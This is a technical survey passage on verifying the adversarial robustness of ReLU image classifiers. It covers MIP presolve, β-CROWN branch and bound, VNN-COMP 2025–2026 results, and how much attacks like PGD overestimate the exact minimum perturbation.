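Tjeng and colleagues measured the same effect on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. Their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, compared with 4,598 seconds when it used symmetric bounds like those in the example.

### Removing binary variables before the search

Tight bounds can also show that a unit is stable (u ≤ 0 or l ≥ 0), and a stable unit needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute bounds for every unit in a preparatory step called the presolve.

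The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case of each incoming term separately. It is exact for the first layer, because pixels vary independently in the box, but it gets looser in later layers, whose inputs depend on one another. A slower method gets tighter bounds by solving two linear programs per unit, one for the smallest z and one for the largest. Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and solve linear programs only for units that could still be on or off. Once a unit is known to be stable, they stop refining its bounds, since better ones would not change the encoding. Using linear programs for every unit from the start raised the average time from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds.

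Computing the bounds for the query's own box matters even more. When Tjeng and colleagues used bounds that held for all possible images, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the solver examined about 650 subproblems per image instead of two.

The presolve also drops any wrong class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other class. The results for five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 show that the total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify.

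| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 layers | adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, 1 layer | certified, semidefinite | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| Small convolutional | certified, linear | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | certified, linear | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |

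"Certified" training optimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The two small convolutional networks differ only in their training, yet one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The slowest network has only 500 ReLUs. It has fewer unstable units than the small convolutional network trained on adversarial examples, but the presolve ruled out none of its nine wrong classes, compared with about three for the convolutional network.

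### Branch and bound with linear bounds

Linear programs are hard to speed up on a GPU. Most of the leading verifiers therefore replace them with bound propagation, which needs little more than the matrix multiplications that GPUs do well. The best known is α,β-CROWN, whose core method comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*. For each query, it works roughly as follows:

1. Relax: enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper one runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), as above, and the lower one is αz for some α between 0 and 1.
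2. Bound: start from the margin and work back through the layers, replacing each ReLU with the upper line if it lowers the margin and the lower line if it raises it. The result is a linear function w·x + b that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over the box is w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁, if the limits on pixel values do not cut into the box.
3. If that minimum is positive, this subproblem is proved.
4. If not, split: choose an unstable ReLU and create two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off. Then repeat from step 1 for each.

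The search ends when every subproblem is proved or when an attack or a subproblem produces an adversarial example. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can tighten the bound by adjusting the α values with gradient ascent.

The toy network is too easy to show this at work, because its relaxation already gives the exact minimum. Adding a second ReLU makes the relaxation loose:

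g₂(x) = 1 − 2x − 8·ReLU(−x − 0.1) + 4·ReLU(−x − 0.2).

The margin is now 1 + 2x to the left of −0.2, so the boundaries lie at −0.5 and 0.5, and ε* = 0.5. At ε = 0.4 the true smallest margin is 0.2, so the correct answer is "robust".

Both units are unstable in this box. The first lowers the margin, so the upper line 0.375(0.4 − x) replaces it. The second raises the margin, so the lower line α(−x − 0.2) replaces it. Together they guarantee a margin of at least

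−0.2 − 0.8α + (1 − 4α)x.

The lowest value of this expression in the box is −2.2 for α = 1, −0.6 for α = 0 and −0.4 for the best choice, α = 0.25. None of these is positive, so the verifier has to split.

Splitting on the first unit completes the proof. If the first unit is off, x is at least −0.1, the second unit is also off, and the margin 1 − 2x is at least 0.2. If the first unit is on, the lower line with α = 1 gives 1 + 2x, which is also at least 0.2.

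If the verifier splits on the second unit first and keeps its original line for the first unit, both halves still have a bound of −0.4 and need another split, which makes four subproblems instead of two. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the choice of unit "imperative for the efficiency" of the search. Wang and colleagues tried two rules on a CIFAR-10 network. One uses a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound, and the other computes the bounds for the most promising candidates. The extra computation cut the average number of subproblems from 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

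The β in the name refers to a fix for a weakness in step 2. A split adds a condition on the input, but the formula there still minimises over the whole box. In the half of the example where the second unit is on, x must be at most −0.2. With the original line for the first unit, the linear bound is −1 − 3x, and the formula returns its value at x = 0.4, which is −2.2, even though that point is outside this half. Wang and colleagues subtract β times the split unit's input, here β(−x − 0.2), with β at least 0. The subtracted term is never negative where the unit is on, so the bound stays valid there. With β = 3, the x terms cancel and the bound rises to −0.4, the best possible with that line.

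This correction also makes the method complete. Some combinations of splits are impossible. In the example, no x has the second unit on and the first one off. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that ordinary linear bounds treat each neuron independently and cannot carry split conditions through the network. With these bounds, the verifier might never rule out an impossible combination, even after splitting every unit. With β, the bound for an impossible combination can rise without limit, so the verifier can discard that combination.

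β-CROWN's main advantage over methods that use linear programs is that it is faster per subproblem. On the same CIFAR-10 network, an older method with linear programs averaged about 1,000 subproblems in 2,368 seconds, or 2.3 seconds each. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN averaged 510,000 subproblems in 226 seconds, or less than half a millisecond each. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues took the older figures from earlier papers and the averages include queries that reached the one-hour limit. But the difference is a factor of about 5,000, so even large errors would not change the conclusion.

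A verifier can split the input box instead of the ReLUs. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as aircraft controllers. With thousands of pixels, the number of pieces grows too fast, so *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits neurons. For attacks that may change only a few pixels but by any amount, *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits on which pixels change.

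### A quick lower bound from an incomplete verifier

Running steps 1 to 3 without splitting gives an incomplete verifier, called CROWN if the slopes are fixed and α-CROWN if they are adjusted. A binary search over ε with such a verifier gives a proved lower bound on ε*, often within seconds. In the two-unit example, this bound is about 0.31, while the true ε* is 0.5. The complete verifier then only has to check perturbation sizes above the bound.

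How much this saves depends on the network. Wang and colleagues compared the shares of 1,000 test images that CROWN and the full β-CROWN search could each prove robust at one fixed ε. The last column gives an upper limit on these shares, obtained from a PGD attack.

| Network | CROWN | β-CROWN with splitting | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 5 × 100 | 16.0% in 0.7 s | 69.9% in 102 s | 84.2% |
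| MNIST, large convolutional | 71.1% in 21 s | 79.3% in 3.1 s | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 24.1% in 1 s | 24.8% in 1.6 s | 24.8% |

The times are averages per image. CROWN ran on CPUs and β-CROWN on a GPU, which explains the odd times in the second row. The incomplete verifier leaves almost nothing for the complete verifier to prove on the ResNet, but it fails to verify most of the robust images on the fully connected network.

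A complete verifier that runs out of time also returns a lower bound, but on the margin rather than on ε*. If the lowest bound among the open subproblems is −0.1 at ε = 0.05, the query stays unresolved and implies nothing about ε*.

### Minimising the distance directly

A mixed-integer program can also look for ε* itself. Tjeng and colleagues' program, MIPVerify, can treat the perturbation size as a variable δ and solve

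minimise δ subject to −δ ≤ xᵢ − x₀ᵢ ≤ δ for every input value i,

together with the ReLU constraints and the condition that another class wins. There is no grid, and a completed run gives the exact minimum up to numerical precision.

In *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed how to turn branch-and-bound verifiers into minimisers of this kind. They extended Marabou, a verifier based on the Reluplex algorithm, into MarabouOpt. For each subproblem, MarabouOpt solves a relaxed program to get a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example. If that bound is no smaller than the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, MarabouOpt discards the subproblem. If the relaxed solution satisfies every ReLU exactly, it is the closest adversarial example in that subproblem. Otherwise, MarabouOpt splits another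 ReLU. MarabouOpt keeps searching after it finds an adversarial example, unlike a verifier answering a yes-or-no query, and uses the example's distance to discard more of the remaining subproblems.

A run that stops early still bounds ε* from both sides. The closest adversarial example found so far gives an upper bound. The smallest relaxed distance among the open subproblems gives a lower bound, because no adversarial example in them can be closer. Suppose an attack on the toy network has found x = −0.31, so the search can stay within the box of size 0.31. Before any split, the relaxed margin is 0.16 + 0.71x, which reaches zero at x = −0.225. Therefore ε* lies between 0.225 and 0.31, and one split is enough to find the exact value.

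If the attack had only found x = −0.35, the same calculation would give a relaxed margin of 0.857x, which is already zero at the starting point, so the lower bound would be 0. The bounds on each ReLU have to hold over the whole search range, and a wide range makes more units unstable and the straight lines looser. A yes-or-no query at a small ε avoids this because its bounds only have to hold within its own box.

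Strong and colleagues say that a binary search over yes-or-no queries makes many computationally demanding, overlapping calls to the verifier. MarabouOpt ran faster than such a search with Marabou, but neither MarabouOpt nor MIPVerify was better on every problem.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, kept the binary search but avoided some of the repetition. Their version of Marabou records each combination of on/off choices that it has proved to contain no adversarial example. That proof also holds in any smaller box, but not necessarily in a larger one. For example, if a query on the toy network at 0.35 has ruled out the case with the ReLU off, the query at 0.25 can skip that case. On an MNIST network with two layers of 256 units, reusing these results reduced the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds.

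For most purposes, yes-or-no queries are more practical. They work with any verifier, including fast GPU-based ones, and a binary search that stops early also gives an upper and a lower bound. Direct minimisation makes most sense for small networks, or when a good attack has already narrowed the range.

### What complete verifiers can handle in 2026

The best evidence of the scale that verifiers can currently handle comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The July 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each query has its own time limit, and for most benchmarks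 the limits total six hours or less. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a time-out scores zero.

α,β-CROWN won the main track, as it had won the 2021 competition. It resolved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries (94%) on a cloud machine with one mid-range GPU. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came third and fourth with 2,679 and 2,637.

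The 94% figure gives too favorable an impression because almost a third of the queries concern a sentence classifier with only 128 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN's results on image benchmarks are more informative.

| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved robust | Refuted | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | fully connected, 7 × 250 | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s on average | 25 | 127 | 84% |
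| CIFAR-100 | ResNets, 17–19 convolutional layers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet, 17 convolutional layers | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 2–3 layers | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Traffic signs | binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 480 s | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 100% |

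The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty here too. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it has only 18 queries, which range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The transformers are much smaller, but α,β-CROWN left 38% of their queries open, even at a perturbation size of 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. Those proofs may not all be correct, because ACT gave 10 incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark excludes nearly all queries with adversarial examples, which could have exposed false proofs.

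Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites existing networks to have more unstable ReLUs while computing exactly the same function. α,β-CROWN resolved all 120 queries, NeuralSAT 90% and PyRAT 78%. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends partly on how its weights implement the function.

The benchmarks' designers also choose hard queries. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that plain CROWN could already prove robust. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, all trained to make proofs easier. Of its 60 queries, 18 were chosen from those that α,β-CROWN had failed to resolve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN resolved 63% of the 60 queries.

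The same networks seem much easier to verify on ordinary test images. Before choosing the 60 queries, the designers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and only 5% of the 60,000 queries timed out. These queries include images that the networks misclassify even without a perturbation. Among correctly classified images, at most about 8% timed out overall, but the share could be as high as 17% for the worst of the six networks. Verifiers can therefore resolve most queries at the usual ε for medium-sized image networks trained this way.

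SuperSimple, a baseline tool in the competition, runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. It never splits, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN helps show how many proofs need branch and bound. In the main track, SuperSimple proved 544 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Splitting was hardly necessary on a malware benchmark, where SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 queries that α,β-CROWN did. On the Challenging Certified Training set, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 27.

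People who use these tools on their own networks should expect somewhat worse results. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) points out that competition teams tune their tools to the benchmarks beforehand. In its tests of verifiers without such tuning on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, no single verifier was best on all queries, so if one times out near the threshold, it is worth trying another.

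Finding ε* is also harder than the competition's task. A competition query tests one perturbation size, which may be far from the threshold, whereas a search for ε* must resolve queries just below and just above it. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to locate ε* to within 0.001 for 1,000 MNIST images on a network with only two layers of 256 units. They succeeded for 160 images with ordinary Marabou and 185 with their improved version. Bosman and colleagues did far better on their 12 MNIST networks, but allowed up to an hour per query.

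## How far attack bounds lie above the exact minimum

An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance d overestimates ε* by the fraction (d − ε*)/ε*, called the excess here. In the toy network, where ε* is 0.3, an attack with d = 0.5 has an excess of 67%. Measuring the excess on a real network requires knowing the exact minimum, so most of the evidence comes from networks small enough for a complete verifier to finish.

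### The average excess

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with the complete verifier Reluplex. Their network had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, and they trained one copy in the ordinary way and another on adversarial examples. They tried to make each copy misclassify ten MNIST images as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases per copy. In each case, the attack supplied an initial upper bound on the smallest perturbation, and a binary search with Reluplex then narrowed the interval containing the minimum to less than 0.001.

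| Training | Cases solved | Mean attack distance | Mean minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

The last column gives the average percentage reduction from the attack's distance to the minimum, computed case by case. The text of the study describes the attack as within 11.6% of the minimum, but a reduction of 11.6% means that the attack's distance is about 13% above the minimum. The true excess is slightly higher, because the search records the upper end of its final interval, which can be up to 0.001 too high. That is 2.6% of the mean minimum on the ordinary network.

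An error of this size hardly affected the comparison between the two networks. In the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both, adversarial training raised the mean minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's mean distance rose by a factor of 4.3. (In seven of the 35 cases, the minimum was smaller on the adversarially trained network.)

Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, with 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. They used nine networks per dataset, combining three architectures with three kinds of training: standard, adversarial with PGD, and adversarial with an extra term that keeps more ReLUs stable. They ran six attacks on each image, added random noise as a seventh method, and kept the smallest distance. They then searched for the exact minimum with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues, limiting its main run to two hours. Marro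 (2022) first presented the resulting dataset, UG100, in *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*.

The study used two groups of attack settings, a strong one and a faster one. The figures below are averages over the nine networks.

| | MNIST, strong | MNIST, faster | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean excess | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |
| Images within 1/255 of the minimum | 79.8% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
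| R² | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

These are good results for heuristic attacks, but the second row is easier to satisfy on CIFAR-10 than it looks because ε* is often small there. For an image with ε* = 0.01, a bound that is 39% too high is still within 1/255 of ε*.

R² measures how closely a straight line fits the relation between the attack distances and the exact ones, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. A high R² means the error is predictable, but the error can still be large. Random noise on CIFAR-10 reached an R² of 0.91 even though its distances exceeded the exact ones by about 1,200% on average. Even at an R² of 0.992, the errors around the line have a standard deviation about 9% as large as that of the distances, which can be substantial relative to a small ε*. Marro and Lombardi value predictability because a constant overestimate of 10% would be easy to correct, although the corrected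 value would no longer be a proved upper bound.

The whole study, including test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or about 1.1 core-hours for each of the 40,590 pairs of network and image. The attacks with the faster settings took about eight hours for all pairs on one desktop computer with a graphics card, or 0.7 seconds per pair. Marro and Lombardi had spent about three months choosing the strong settings by hand and derived the faster ones from them, and the eight hours don't include this preparation. Someone who runs the same attacks with a library's default settings may well get looser bounds.

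### Why some bounds are far too high

Carlini and colleagues found many cases in which the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the best one the attack found, so the attack's distance exceeded the minimum by 43% to 67%. They explain that gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, a point that no small step improves although a better point exists elsewhere. When they moved the starting point slightly towards the nearest adversarial example, gradient descent found it. Moving the starting point in a random direction did not help much.

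The toy network has the same problem, but it has only one input, so a random start has a fair chance of landing on the correct side. An MNIST image supplies 784 inputs, and a random step in 784 dimensions typically moves only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction (28 is the square root of 784). This is probably why the random steps achieved so little.

If the attack did badly at turning an image into one digit, it often did badly for other digits too. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the attack's distances were 27% to 89% above the exact minima. When Carlini and colleagues examined the most extreme images, they found that the first descent steps led away from the nearest adversarial example for most of the targets. The nine searches all start from the same image, where the same ReLUs are on, and all begin by trying to lower the score of the same correct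 class.

The exact minimum ε* is the smallest of the nine targeted minima, and the attack's bound on it is the smallest of the nine distances the attack finds. The bound's excess over ε* therefore can't be larger than the attack's excess for the class that is truly nearest. It can be smaller if the attack does better on another class that is almost as near. This is less likely when the attack's errors are correlated across classes, so nine targeted runs from one starting point protect less against a loose bound than nine independent attempts would.

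*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) includes an example showing that attacks with random restarts can fail too. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts attacked an MNIST test image of an 8 on a convolutional network with six hidden layers, trained to be provably robust at ε = 0.1. It found no misclassified image at that size, but a mixed-integer solver found one within the same ε that the network classifies as a 2.

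Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss around this image and gave two reasons for the failure. First, the adversarial region lies in a corner of the box, and PGD bounces between the edges without reaching that corner unless the step size becomes small enough. Second, the gradients in a large part of the box point towards a different place, where the network still classifies the image correctly. A shrinking step size, as in Auto-PGD, should help with the bouncing but not with the misleading gradients. More restarts help only if some land outside the region where the gradients are misleading.

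### What each attack adds to a pool

UG100 also shows how much the excess depends on the choice of attacks. The table gives the mean excess with strong settings for each attack alone and for the pool of seven without that attack. BIM is the iterative version of FGSM.

| Method | MNIST, alone | MNIST, pool without it | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, pool without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 4.35% | 20.0% | 2.21% |
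| PGD | 11.0% | 4.26% | 19.4% | 2.50% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 4.65% | 10.7% | 3.83% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 6.76% | 509% | 2.54% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 4.33% | 6.1% | 4.02% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 4.09% | 31.8% | 2.21% |
| Random noise | 414% | 4.09% | 1,207% | 2.21% |
| All seven | | 4.09% | | 2.21% |

The pool of attacks gives much tighter bounds than any single attack. On MNIST, the best single attack has an excess of 10.9%, compared with 4.09% for the pool. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 6.1% and 2.21%. The ranking of attacks also changes between the datasets. DeepFool is the best single attack on CIFAR-10, but four others do better on MNIST.

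An attack's average performance is a poor guide to how much it improves a pool of attacks. Brendel-Bethge has a mediocre average on MNIST, but removing it worsens the pool's results more than removing any other attack. It came within 1/255 of the minimum on 59% of the images, a higher share than any other attack, but its average is poor because it did very badly on some of the rest. Those failures don't matter in a pool, where a smaller distance from another attack replaces them. FGSM and random noise don't measurably improve the pool.

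The gains shrink quickly as the pool of attacks grows. Marro and Lombardi picked the best pool of each size by its R². On MNIST, the excess was 11.0% with PGD alone, 8.0% after adding Carlini-Wagner, and 4.7% after adding Brendel-Bethge. Two more attacks lowered it only to 4.1%. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool, PGD and Carlini-Wagner together brought the excess to 2.5%. With the faster settings, the combination of DeepFool and Brendel-Bethge did equally well. Three or four attacks of different kinds seem to be enough on networks like these.

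The Brendel-Bethge results may also explain why the strong settings did slightly worse than the faster ones on CIFAR-10. The attack's excess there was 509% with the strong settings and 51% with the faster ones. The strong settings make its steps a hundred times smaller but allow only 25 times as many, so it probably stopped long before it had finished. BIM had the same tiny steps and found no adversarial example for 8% of the images. A setting meant to be more thorough can make a bound worse, and a quick test on a few images would reveal this.

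### Adversarial examples that PGD misses at a fixed size

Tjeng and colleagues measured a different kind of error, which is how many adversarial examples PGD misses at a fixed ε. They ran PGD on the whole test set and then used their complete verifier to find out how many it had missed. "Error" in the table is the share of test images that the network misclassifies with or without a perturbation. The proved error is a range where the verifier ran out of time on some images. The last column, calculated from their figures, counts only vulnerable images, which the network classifies correctly when unperturbed but misclassifies under some perturbation.

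| Training | Network | ε | Error found by PGD | Proved error | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, linear | MNIST, small convolutional | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| | the same, trained for 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| | the same, trained for 0.3 | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| | the same, trained for 0.4 | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| Adversarial examples | MNIST, fully connected | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
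| Adversarial examples | MNIST, small convolutional | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| Certified, semidefinite | MNIST, fully connected | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 28–72% |
| Certified, linear | CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| Certified, linear | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

The ranges are too wide to rank the training methods. On the adversarially trained convolutional network, PGD may have missed anywhere from almost none to half of the vulnerable images. On the network with semidefinite training, it missed at least 28% and at most 68%. The upper bound would be 72%, but an earlier verifier had already proved 372 of the unresolved images robust.

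The effect of ε is clearer. In the four rows for the small convolutional MNIST network, the share missed rises from 11% to 43% as ε goes from 0.1 to 0.4. Each of these networks was trained for its own ε, however, so the training changes along with ε. Gowal and colleagues report results for a single network trained for 0.4 and attacked using PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts. PGD missed at most 21% of the vulnerable images at 0.2, 30% at 0.3 and 34% at 0.4. These figures are upper limits, because Gowal and colleagues counted every unresolved image as vulnerable, but the limits also rise with ε.

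To see which images PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by their exact ε*, in steps of 0.01, and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when ε* was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as ε* approached the tested ε. When ε* is far below ε, a large part of the box tends to lead to some adversarial example, but as ε* nears ε, the adversarial examples shrink to a thin region at the edge that few starting points lead to. At the same ε*, PGD also did worse on networks trained for a larger ε. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this to make a network that isn't robust look robust to PGD, by training it so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the tested ε.

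Missing 43% of the vulnerable images is compatible with an average excess of 4%, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose an attack's distance is always exactly 4% above ε*. At ε = 0.4, it misses every vulnerable image with ε* between 0.385 and 0.4 and succeeds on all the others. If 43% of the vulnerable images fall in that narrow band, it misses 43% of them. Robust accuracy at a single ε can therefore be badly wrong even when the distances are good, especially if ε is the size for which the network was trained. Conversely, a miss at 0.4 does not show how large the excess is, because PGD might have succeeded at 0.41 or only at 0.6.

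### Inputs without a proved minimum

The excess is known only where the verifier proved the minimum. Marro and Lombardi left out all results for which MIPVerify had not proved its answer optimal, on average 11.95% of MNIST results and 16.30% of CIFAR-10 results. They also dropped every image on which MIPVerify crashed for at least one network. Results differ widely between networks. Each cell below gives the mean excess with strong settings, followed by the share of images with a proved minimum.

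| Network | Parameters | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with stable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.5% (95%) | 2.5% (99.6%) | 2.1% (82%) |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.4% (75%) | 4.3% (86%) | 4.8% (76%) |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.5% (86%) | 8.8% (97%) | 4.8% (96%) |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.6% (81%) | 4.4% (83%) | 0.3% (93%) |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.4% (56%) | 3.2% (59%) | 1.4% (82%) |
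| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.1% (100%) | 3.1% (100%) | 2.4% (100%) |

The missing images are almost certainly not a random sample, so leaving them out can bias the results. The verifier fails more often on robust images, because a larger ε* forces it to search a larger box with more unstable ReLUs. A more direct bias arises because Marro and Lombardi limited MIPVerify's search to the attack's distance multiplied by a safety factor. A loose attack bound therefore made the box larger and the problem harder, so the images on which the attacks did worst were probably the most likely to be missing.

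In the 2017 comparison, the mean attack distance on the ordinary network was nearly twice as large for unsolved cases as for solved ones. It was 0.042 for the 38 solved cases and 0.063 for all 90, which implies a mean of about 0.078 for the 52 unsolved cases.

Counting unsolved cases at the best distance found before the time-out makes the estimate of the gap worse. Carlini and colleagues also report averages calculated this way, and the reduction on the ordinary network drops from 11.6% to 6.0%. The attack looks about twice as good only because Reluplex had shortened the distance by an average of about 2% in the unsolved cases when its time ran out. It is unknown how much more Reluplex could have shortened it.

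The effect of the omissions in UG100 depends on the network. CIFAR-10 C is the best evidence that they don't explain the small excess, since MIPVerify solved every remaining image and the excess was still only 2.1% to 3.1%. The result for CIFAR-10 B with standard training is much less certain. Its excess of 1.4% was measured on 56% of the images, and if the other 44% averaged 10%, the average for all images would be 5.2%.

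A study can limit this uncertainty without solving more cases, because a mixed-integer solver that stops early still gives a proved lower bound on the minimum distance. If the attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.050 and the solver has ruled out any closer than 0.045, the attack's distance for that image is at most about 11% above the minimum. Reporting such limits for the unsolved images would bound the average excess, as the ranges in the table of PGD misses bound robust accuracy.

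### Single inputs and larger networks

The average excess can differ widely from the excess on any one image. An average of 4% could come from an excess of 4% on every image, or from 40% on a tenth of them and none on the rest. The averaging method can also hide errors. Marro and Lombardi describe their figure as the amount by which the mean attack distance exceeds the mean exact distance, which gives robust images more weight. For example, if two images have ε* of 0.01 and 0.19, and an attack finds distances of 0.02 and 0.19, the mean attack distance is 0.105 and the mean exact distance is 0.100. The excess is then 5%, although the bound for the less robust image is twice the exact minimum. Calculating the excess for each image first and then averaging gives 50%.

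The attack bound was within 1/255 of the exact minimum for 98% of images on MNIST A with standard training, but for only 49% on MNIST C with adversarial training. Adversarial training gave the highest average excess on both datasets, 5.2% on MNIST and 3.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.1% and 1.7% for standard training. Attacks may therefore overstate robustness most for the networks that are meant to be robust, which is a risk when evaluating defences.

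All 18 networks in UG100 are tiny by current standards. Marro and Lombardi searched for about four months for architectures that were reasonably accurate and that MIPVerify could handle, but the CIFAR-10 networks still classify only 32% to 56% of unperturbed images correctly. Within this group, size did not make the bounds worse. MNIST A has about 30 times as many parameters as MNIST B, yet its excess is lower with every kind of training. However, A has one fully connected hidden layer and B has one convolutional layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, and neither network is as deep as a modern one.

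The largest network in these exact comparisons is the CIFAR-10 ResNet of Tjeng and colleagues, which has 107,496 ReLUs. Their verifier timed out on only 0.31% of the test images. PGD missed between 18% and 23% of the vulnerable images, so misses also occur on much larger networks. This miss rate doesn't measure how far attack distances exceed the exact minimum, though, and certified training had made this network unusually easy to verify.

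When exact values are unavailable, comparing attacks still gives a lower bound on how far the weaker ones overestimate ε*, because ε* can't be above any valid upper bound. For example, in tests by Pintor and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, FMN found a median distance of 0.040, while Brendel-Bethge, with one setting for the whole dataset, found 0.054. Brendel-Bethge's median was therefore at least 35% above the true median. The comparison gives no such lower bound for the best attack, whose excess could be zero or more.

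Lower bounds from fast incomplete verifiers usually don't help much in judging how far an attack bound lies above the exact minimum, because even on small MNIST networks Tjeng and colleagues found that the best of them averaged less than half the true minimum. Suppose an attack gives 0.030 for an image and an incomplete verifier gives 0.014. The attack bound could be as much as 114% above the minimum, but on small networks most of a gap like this came from the lower bound. If a complete verifier proved that the image has no adversarial example within 0.028, the excess would be at most about 7%.

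## What attacks and complete verification cost in running time

An attack's running time is fairly predictable because the user sets the number of steps in advance. A verifier's running time depends on how many cases it has to consider, and nobody knows that number until the verifier finishes.

### Counting the work in an attack search

For each input, a binary search with a fixed-size attack takes at most

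queries × restarts × steps × time per gradient evaluation.

*Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026) presents PGD as a loop of steps inside a loop of restarts. A binary search runs this attack at successive perturbation sizes until the remaining interval is narrower than a chosen margin. Eight runs, each with 10 restarts of 40 steps, take 8 × 10 × 40 = 3,200 gradient evaluations. Halving the margin adds one run, or 400 evaluations, while doubling the number of restarts adds 3,200.

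Each gradient evaluation takes a forward and a backward pass, so this search uses up to 6,400 passes per image. That is more than three times the limit of 2,000 passes in AttackBench, a comparison of minimum-norm and fixed-size attacks by Cinà and colleagues.

Some options multiply the running time further. A targeted attack that tries nine wrong classes can take nine times as long as an untargeted one, and on CIFAR-10 Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured a factor of about seven. Against networks with random components, an attack may use expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over several runs at every step. With ten runs per step, the attack needs ten times as much computation. According to *Less is more*, a study of AutoAttack's components, EoT generally brings only modest gains, and shortened versions of AutoAttack often match the full sequence with much less computation.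 The full sequence takes up to 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 runs of Square Attack per query, so eight queries could take 15,200 iterations and 40,000 runs.

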